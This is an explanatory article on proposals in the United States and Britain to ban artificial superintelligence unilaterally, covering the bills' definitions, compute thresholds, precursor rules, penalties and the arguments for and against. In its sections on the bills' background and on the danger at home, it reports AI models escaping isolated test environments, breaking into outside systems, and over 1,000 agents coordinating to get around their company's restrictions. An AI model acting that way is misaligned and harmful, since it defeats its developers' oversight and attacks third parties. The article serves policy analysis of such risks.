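# Banning superintelligence in one country alone: the case for it, and the arguments that it would fail or cost too much

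## What it means for one country to ban superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies have announced that they intend to build it. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to outlaw it in their own countries, although no treaty requires other countries to do the same. Such a law is a unilateral ban, which one country adopts without waiting for others. Critics compare it to unilateral disarmament, in which a state gives up a weapon or a weapons programme without a matching commitment from its rivals. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the country would give up and what its rivals would do.

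### Superintelligence, loss of control and training compute

People who want to ban ASI define it differently. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the petition that made the demand widely known, concerns systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The same American non-profit's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) sets a lower threshold, which is outperforming all humans at *most* such tasks. The American bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, requires only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the test in the British bill is whether a system could seriously damage national security by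 neutralising or getting round the authorities, with no comparison to humans. The choice of definition matters because a wide one could ban products already on sale, while a narrow one might not apply to anything until the dangerous system exists.

President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" more ambiguous. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An American official who promises to encourage super intelligence may therefore mean any kind of AI.

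A ban is supposed to prevent loss of control, which happens when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way that they cannot stop or reverse. Sanders used the phrase more loosely when he told reporters that technology companies "are losing control". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents his office had in mind. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations, though Mondaq attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left the test environments connected to the internet. These incidents are decent evidence that developers fail to foresee what their systems will do, but weaker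 evidence for a system so capable that nobody can shut it down, which is what campaigners fear most.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like it because a company can calculate it before training begins, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. One part of the American bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But each year, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, cites an estimate by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000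 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that drop presumably comes from cheaper chips, so it overstates the gain from better methods, but methods have clearly improved. The American bill would have an official adjust the threshold every year.

### From the 2025 Statement to the bills of 2026

The demand began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on the later petition, describes the letter as an attempt to impose prior restraint on all frontier development. That petition, the Statement, followed on 22 October 2025. It dropped the fixed period and targeted only superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)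 noted the unusual coalition behind it, which included Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as well as Steve Bannon and the Duke of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

The institute published a US poll alongside the Statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures don't support that conclusion, because he counts everyone who did not endorse unregulated development as an opponent of racing. A person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

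Bills to ban superintelligence came eleven months later, after the summer's incidents. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced one drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against ASI. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their legislation on 23 and 24 September. Some employees of the leading companies endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher quoted by name in the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Senate bill had not moved in committee by 2 December, but Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders would reintroduce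 it in January, when the Democrats take over both chambers.

American companies build the most capable systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. China is the other leading power, and some of its largest internet companies, including Alibaba, also say they are pursuing superintelligence. The United Kingdom is a smaller player. Its influence comes mostly from its researchers and the AI Security Institute, a state body that studies how advanced models behave.

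### A permanent ban, a pause, a conditional ban and a treaty

A permanent ban has no expiry date and names no conditions for repeal, while a pause ends when stated conditions are met. Sanders and Casar have proposed a bill that contains a permanent ban on ASI and a pause on "advanced" AI above the compute threshold. The pause would last until a new federal department was running and had set safety rules. It would immediately halt the training of new frontier models, whereas the ban concerns systems that nobody has built, unless its definition turns out to be wider than they intend.

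A conditional ban here means a national law that takes effect or stays in effect depending on what other governments do. A parliament could pass a ban that starts on the day the United States and China adopt their own, or one that starts immediately and lapses after two years if no rival has adopted one.

The 2025 Statement fits none of these categories neatly. Its signatories want a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Strictly speaking, this is a pause with no end date, and it is not a conditional ban because its conditions concern science and public opinion. One signatory, however, insisted in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, not just a pause like the one proposed in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety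 measures. The two readings are compatible and differ mainly in how soon, if ever, one expects the conditions to be met.

A treaty binds every state that joins it, and it can provide for inspections and for penalties against those who cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fullest case for a treaty in this debate. It argues that a government that understood superintelligence would refuse to build it out of self-preservation, just as it would refuse to start a nuclear war it expected to lose. It says that people who predict defectors are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that the real odds are nothing like that. For leaders who misjudge the odds, it calls for an alliance of major powers that is ready to use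 force. It also concedes that world leaders may never come to share its estimate, which is a bigger problem for a country acting alone because it has no such alliance behind it.

A company's own delay differs from a national ban because the company can end it at any time and it doesn't bind competitors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in late November 2026, and that OpenAI had earlier paused work on most of its capable models, which OpenAI said put it at a competitive disadvantage.

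### Acting first, or acting regardless

Critics and supporters both tend to blur two meanings of "unilateral." A country may ban superintelligence first while it seeks a treaty, hoping its example and diplomacy will persuade others to join. Or it may do so because it thinks the ban is right or prudent even if every rival carries on.

Most campaigners for prohibition want a national ban to lead to an international one, and it is hard to find a prominent campaign that considers a national ban enough. The American bill would make it national policy to pursue international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against ASI anywhere in the world. Casar says in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that he wants agreements "so that no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful to control. The British bill also lists promoting an international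 prohibition among its purposes.

President Trump does not want to negotiate the kind of agreement the sponsors have in mind. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The summary that Sanders and Casar published has no provision for the ban to lapse if no treaty follows. Legally, then, the ban would apply with or without a treaty, and the hope of reaching one lies in the diplomacy around the law. If talks failed, supporters would have to repeal the law or defend it on grounds that do not depend on what rivals do.

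### Why ControlAI opposes a data-centre ban

ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, favours a national ban on ASI but worries about disarmament. Writing on its behalf, Leahy and Alfour reject a proposal to ban building new data centres in the United States. They think it would be ineffective, since companies could put the money into better algorithms, run more powerful models in existing data centres, or build in other countries. They also think the country would lose a great deal. They class data centres as ASI precursors, the tools, techniques and resources critical to developing ASI, and most precursors have other uses in war, science and business. Giving them up alone, they argue, would be "a step of unilateral disarmament" and a "leap of faith" that China would have no reason to reward. They instead recommend international agreements on precursors that take effect only once a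 critical mass of countries has joined.

Leahy and Alfour treat ASI itself differently and say it is good for countries to ban it unilaterally. They argue that a system that nobody can control, and that could stage a coup, threatens the government of the country where it is built as much as anyone abroad, so a state that renounces it would lose nothing it could have used. This argument depends on ASI being uncontrollable. If a developer could keep such a system under control even for a few years, it would be an enormous military and economic asset, and renouncing it would be disarmament. Leahy and Alfour also do not claim that a national ban is enough. They write that a plan that leaves adversaries free to build ASI cannot prevent it.

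Leahy and Alfour's distinction between ASI and its precursors is also harder to apply in law than to state. Acting only once ASI exists would be too late, so an enforceable ban has to cover the precursors as well. ControlAI's own British bill would have the government monitor and restrict them. The American pause would stop the training of large models outright, and by Leahy and Alfour's reasoning it looks much closer to the data-centre ban they oppose than to the ASI ban they support. They could reply that a restriction need only apply where a precursor would contribute materially to ASI, which leaves ordinary uses alone. That may be so, but someone would have to decide when a contribution is material, and a mistake would harm the United States far more than Britain.

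### The arguments in dispute

Five arguments favour a ban that one country adopts alone:

- The danger arises at home, because a system that escapes its developers threatens the country they work in whatever happens abroad.
- Followers depend on the leader, whose published research, models and departing staff they use to catch up, so that a leader who stops also slows them down.
- A first step invites a second, since a rival that sees real restraint has less to fear from restraining itself.
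- Losing control harms the builder too, which makes the contest, in the words of If Anyone Builds It, "a race to suicide" with no prize for the winner.
- Doing wrong is not excused because others would do it, so a state that believes ASI endangers everyone should not build it even if somebody else will.

Only the hope of a second step depends on a rival choosing restraint. Followers who depend on the leader would slow down whether they wanted to or not. The other three arguments would still hold if a rival raced ahead, though by then a government might find little comfort in them.

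Four arguments stand on the other side:

- Rivals continue, and, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote of AI in general, a decision not to build may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".
- The work moves abroad, as companies take their money, staff and data centres to countries that allow it.
- Nobody can define or enforce the ban, an objection that Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) sharpens with the charge that AI already in use has the forbidden traits.
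- The costs are large, because the limits needed to enforce a ban would also hold back AI that the country relies on for its economy and its defence.

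## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence surpasses it. The sponsors' first summary did not clearly distinguish the two, and a ban worded that way could have outlawed a product that had just come out. By 23 September they had changed the wording.

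### What the bill would prohibit

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill's text defines ASI as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) adds owning and funding to the list. If courts applied the funding ban to American money sent overseas, investors could not pay a foreign laboratory to do the forbidden work.

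A later Congress could still repeal the permanent ban, as Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out.

The bill also targets systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. These are abilities of a finished system, unlike the data centres and other resources that Leahy and Alfour call precursors.

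The precursor rules would probably affect companies long before the ban on ASI did. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July have already shown one of the listed traits, carrying out an unauthorised cyberattack. Accounts differ on what would happen to such a model. Roll Call describes an outright ban on systems with these traits and The Standard describes restrictions, while in the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal would be the mildest outcome for a company, but it is hard to do. A model trained to refuse a task often keeps the underlying ability, and further training can bring it back.

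Company decision-makers and individuals working outside a company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive meant to build ASI. HK01 reports that employees who do not make decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," in which the government would cancel a company's charter and force it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk. The company could also forfeit its intellectual property and other assets.

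Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Such severe terms are reasonable if ASI is as dangerous as they believe. But inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon by its materials, and they have no comparable test for a superintelligence.

The sponsors' summaries leave unclear whether the ban would bind the military. They describe a ban on any "person or entity" developing ASI and mention no exemption for the armed forces. However, American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. "Entity" may be broad enough to include it, but a government laboratory could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. The ban would still bind the private companies that supply much of the Pentagon's advanced AI. The gap would matter most if the government took over a company's project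 and finished it in secret, because the law would then have stopped only private developers from building superintelligence.

### The pause and the new department

According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations during the pause, nor deploy one they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose.) People could presumably keep using models already on the market, but read literally, these terms would stop a company from retraining one to repair a dangerous flaw. The sponsors want the department to supervise such repairs, but it might not exist for much of the pause.

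The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Once the department was running, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from it, according to Stan. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, Tom's Guide reports.

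The department would have to be fully staffed before the pause could end, and that could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, the last cabinet department that Congress created, opened about two months after its founding law was enacted in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well. The president would also have much influence over how long the pause lasted, because he would appoint the secretary. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by having weak rules approved quickly, or prolong it, perhaps without meaning to, by refusing to fill the posts.

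The bill is unilateral rather than conditional, because neither the pause nor the ban starts or ends based on what foreign governments do. But the new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements the bill calls for, and the government would use export controls, which limit sales of sensitive goods such as advanced chips to other countries. These duties make the proposal less like disarmament than its critics suggest, because a state that gives up a weapon alone does not usually try to deny its rivals the materials as well.

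### Which systems the definition would catch

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. In the release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". The sponsors' later definition therefore requires higher performance in more domains.

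The earlier wording does not distinguish AGI from ASI. If Brockman was right about Astra, that wording would have covered it. Even if he was wrong, the wording requires only a broad range of tasks, which is much less than all tasks. The leading chatbots of late 2026 translate, write software, summarise legal documents and answer examination questions at least as well as many competent adults, and that range is arguably broad enough to meet the definition.

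Under the later wording, a system that merely equals humans is legal. But neither version specifies which humans. Courts could compare a system with a typical adult, with a trained professional or with the best specialist in each field, and the answer changes what the law forbids:

| Wording | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with the best specialists |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" (3 September) | Probably catches the leading chatbots of several companies | Might catch Astra, depending on how many fields make a broad range |
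| "Exceeds" across "most domains" (23 September) | Might catch the leading models if only work done on a computer counts | Probably catches nothing on the market |

Counting the domains is just as hard. Mathematics could be one domain or fifty, and someone would have to decide whether running a business for a year or comforting a patient is a cognitive task. A developer facing prosecution would choose a list on which humans still outperform the AI most of the time, and the prosecutor would dispute it with a different list.

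The second definition, about disempowering humanity, does not compare systems with humans, and neither does the test in the British bill. The sponsors narrowed this definition too. Their first summary included systems capable of "undermining" the US government, which could describe a good hacking tool or even a propaganda campaign, while the later release includes only those capable of "overthrowing" it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so an evaluator would have to infer it from separate results on hacking, persuasion and weapon design.

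Axios reported that Sanders described the target more narrowly on X, writing of "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". A statute with that wording would not cover today's products, but it might not apply to any system until that system had already escaped human control.

Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, relays the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to critics who say that nobody can define superintelligence. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right that a vague boundary does not by itself make a law unworkable, since drug regulators also have to decide what counts as safe enough. But a drug company learns the regulator's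 decision before it sells anything, while a researcher who risks 20 years in prison needs to know what the law forbids before training a model. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits.

The department could reduce the problem by ruling on each system when the company submits its plans, but it would then be relying on forecasts of what the system will be able to do, which are often wrong. It could refuse permission whenever there was serious doubt, as supporters of the ban would want. The working definition of ASI would then include any system about which the department had serious doubts.

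### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The bill sets its threshold for the pause at half that amount, though GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was three and a half years old when Sanders introduced the bill. Casar has said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it would stop every leading developer from training its next flagship model. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. Under that bill, the definition could change only if the Secretary of Energy proposed a new one and Congress approved it.

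A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The usual method is to multiply the number of active parameters (the adjustable values inside the model that are in use at any one time) by the number of words and word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Amazon's Ergo model, which Jeff Bezos unveiled on 1 December, has 55 billion active parameters, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). By this method, Amazon would have reached 10²⁵ operations if it trained Ergo on about 30 trillion words and word fragments.

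Ergo also shows how hard the pause might be to enforce. Amazon has released it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, fine-tune it and run it on their own machines. If Ergo is above the threshold, the pause would forbid these users to fine-tune it. The department can inspect the few companies that train frontier models, because training needs enormous data centres that are difficult to hide, but it has no practical way to inspect everyone with a copy of a model.

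Better methods could quickly make this threshold outdated. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take 2×10²⁵ operations in 2023, 10²⁵ in 2024 and 2.5×10²⁴ in 2026, a quarter of the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's abilities with little or no extra training compute, by having it work longer on each question or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

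To keep up in this example, the secretary would have to halve the threshold every year, bringing it to about 3×10²³ operations after five years. Far more companies and universities could afford a training run of that size, so the department would have many more developers to watch. If the secretary left the threshold alone, increasingly dangerous models would escape review. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable test for a pause of a year or two, but it suits the charter system less well because that system is supposed to last.

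### The danger at home

The sponsors want to act before a treaty because they believe the danger is already inside the country. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announcing the bill, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet in July. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the release. The release also cites break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta. All three companies are American, so American inspectors could have examined the tests without foreign permission, and a treaty with China would have added little.

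The release also quotes the companies' promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system exceeded what they could operate safely and they lacked safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That charge is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work, though they did so voluntarily.

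Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Sanders made the same point in the Senate on 2 December, saying that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. These comparisons are good arguments for having a regulator but weaker ones for a permanent ban, because a health department lets a restaurant reopen once the kitchen is clean. Closing a restaurant also gives no advantage to a foreign power, whereas the bill's critics worry that a ban would.

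Competition among American companies is a stronger argument for a domestic ban than these comparisons are. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. Any of them that slows down alone can expect to lose customers and staff to the others. A national law would bind them all at once, as a treaty binds countries.

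How much safer a ban would make the United States still depends on the rest of the world. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers have a 10% chance of building an ASI they cannot control, and that developers elsewhere have a separate 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19%. An effective American ban would reduce it to 10%, a large gain even if nobody else stopped. But if the ban drove researchers and money abroad and raised the foreign risk to 19%, the gain would disappear. The argument from danger at home therefore holds even if rivals continue, provided that an American ban does not make them much more dangerous.

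### Critics, and supporters of regulation who held back

President Trump regards AI as a race, saying in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, according to Roll Call. His Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, The Standard reports. The bill would require such licensing. According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that the United States would slow down while China continued. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, objects mainly to the lost benefits. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine and productivity.

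Sanders answered the objection about China by telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, though conservative, was smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty, and that "we can do that again now". The example supports negotiation but gives little support for acting first. The 1987 treaty required both sides to destroy their intermediate-range missiles under inspection, and Reagan had deployed American missiles in Europe during the talks. A critic could cite the same history as a reason to keep building until China signs.

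Some people who want regulation have also stopped short of endorsing the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a more measured approach was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and President Xi of China. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the bill's release by calling for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Someone with this view can agree with the sponsors about the danger and still doubt that the first law should bind only Americans.

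Sanders conceded in his December speech that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). His opponents also claim to be cautious, but they think the reckless course is to let China build the most powerful systems first. Each side is guarding against a different disaster, so an appeal to caution cannot settle which is right.

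### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors in the House, called on the party to put the pause, the regulation and the ban at the top of its agenda from its first day in control. In early December both versions were still in committee, the Senate bill in Commerce, Science and Transportation and the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends in January, so Sanders has to introduce his again.

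Democratic majorities can give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote, but they are unlikely to make it law while Trump is president. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Not all Democrats support the ban, either. It comes from the party's progressive wing, and prominent Democrats such as Governor Wes Moore of Maryland have proposed their own plans to regulate AI.

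Sanders seems to be preparing for a longer campaign. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described Sanders's 2 December speech as part of a political playbook centred on human survival and a ban on superintelligence. The declaration had no legal effect because, as Gioino noted, only a president can declare a national emergency.

In the speech, Sanders called the November votes against data centres "an unmistakable message". Most of the proposed restrictions passed, but counts differ. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, while Landes cites a count of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot. Landes attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and people can oppose a nearby data centre for those reasons without wanting to ban any of the AI it runs.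 Sanders has better evidence in a Politico poll, in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The poll shows widespread fear, but not support for any particular law.

### Amodei's speed limit

Two days before the speech, Amodei published an essay that rejected a halt but proposed slowing development. According to Phillips, Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Amodei also asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, an idea others in the industry immediately attacked. Common Dreams overstated the training delay when it reported that Anthropic was "halting" development of its most advanced models.

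The 14-day wait addresses the fear that each model will help to build the next one faster until people can no longer follow the process. At the present pace, the wait would change little. If a company takes six months to develop each generation, 14 more days lengthen the cycle by about 8%. But if AI did most of the research and each generation took only two weeks, the same wait would double the time. The rule would therefore slow a company most when development is fastest, which is also when its staff would most need time for testing.

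Amodei's proposal differs most clearly from the bill on the use of AI to do AI research. In the release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar says the bill would immediately halt the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Amodei would let that work continue at a limited speed. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed a middle course, with "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman also wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

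Neither an American speed limit nor an American ban would bind Chinese developers, but a speed limit would put much less of the American lead at risk. A company that waited 14 days after each of four new models would lose eight weeks, out of a lead that Amodei usually puts at six to twelve months. However, the limit could not keep anyone from eventually building superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar intend the law to prevent.

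## The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced his bill on 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced theirs. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech to propose a new law, as Stan explains. ControlAI had already drafted the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did, and would have no expiry date.

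Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, and it belongs to an American company. The British bill could therefore prevent much less by itself than the American one, and its supporters rely more on what other countries would do next.

### A definition by effect

ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines ASI as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq quotes almost the same wording from the bill Sobel introduced.

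Sobel had earlier written in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that companies were trying to build superintelligence, which he described as AI that could outcompete humans at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks. A regulator would apply a definition like that by comparing the system with people, but would apply the bill's definition by comparing it with the defences of the British state.

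The change avoids some of the problems with the American wording, because nobody has to count cognitive domains or decide which humans to use for comparison. It also brings the definition closer to the danger campaigners fear. A system that outperforms every doctor and translator stays legal if it poses no threat to the state, but one that could disable the army's communications is illegal even if it writes badly.

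But the definition depends on the state's defences as much as on the AI. A model could stop counting as a superintelligence if the government repaired the weakness that the model could exploit. The definition also doesn't require the AI to act by itself. A model that obeys its users perfectly might qualify if a hostile state could use it to cripple the government.

A recent attack shows how hard the test would be to apply. In late November, hackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the department took services offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The department is part of the government, so the attackers arguably used AI to circumvent one of the protected authorities. But payments continued and there was no evidence that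 personal data was stolen, so a prosecutor would struggle to show serious damage to national security. If a worse attack with the same tools had met the test, the tools would have counted as superintelligent in law even before the attack, when nobody knew they qualified.

Regulators need to know whether an AI could defeat the police and the army before it does any damage. They can't test this directly, but they can measure narrower abilities. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, cites tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year. However, regulators can't tell from this trend how long a task a model must be able to complete before the intelligence services can no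 longer stop it.

A definition by capability is easier to test, because a regulator can give people and the system the same tasks, compare the results, and see whether the system is approaching the human level. But that level may have little to do with the danger. A model might threaten the state long before it surpassed people at most tasks, or it might surpass them and still be easy to switch off.

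### How the bill would restrict precursors

The drafters deal with this problem by regulating precursors, which they sort into three types:

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers keep a register of customers and report to the government | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against material improvement | Fine, or life imprisonment for deliberately improving a skill |
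| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research with little human direction | Nobody may pursue it | Life imprisonment |

In practice, regulators would therefore use capability tests to enforce a definition based on effects. The Home Secretary would set the precautions and could specify thresholds that count as evidence that a skill had improved. The draft also requires a statement to Parliament explaining how each precaution reduces the risk and why the rules go no further than necessary. This statement must be reviewed at least every six months.

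The British bill has no compute threshold, unlike the American pause. It would let companies build as many data centres as they liked, provided the government could find out who used them. This fits Leahy and Alfour's argument against one country giving up data centres on its own.

Training a frontier model in Britain would still be legally risky. Models that improve at programming usually improve at hacking too, and the draft would have developers manage such side effects. If a company's work materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of helping to develop ASI. The prosecutor would also have to show that the company had acted unreasonably, but a cautious company might prefer to train elsewhere. The bill could then work much like a pause on frontier training in Britain.

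The rules could also catch defensive work. Suppose a British security firm trains a system to break into networks by itself, and sells it only to hospitals that want to find their own weaknesses. The firm has deliberately improved a listed skill, and its good intentions are not a defence. It could stay within the law by having its staff direct each important step, but the product would then be slower, and attackers would not follow the same rule.

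The ban on automated AI research would have the most immediate effect. AISI has warned Burnham that companies are already using AI to build their next models. The draft forbids this only where an AI system influences the methods or goals of the research and no person has approved those methods or goals before each material stage. For the listed skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". It has no such provision for research, so a company might be able to keep the work legal by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed. Parliament could close this gap with one amendment.

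A company that broke the ban on ASI could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a system without letting its developer watch. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. The ban would bind the government itself, a point that the American sponsors' summaries leave open.

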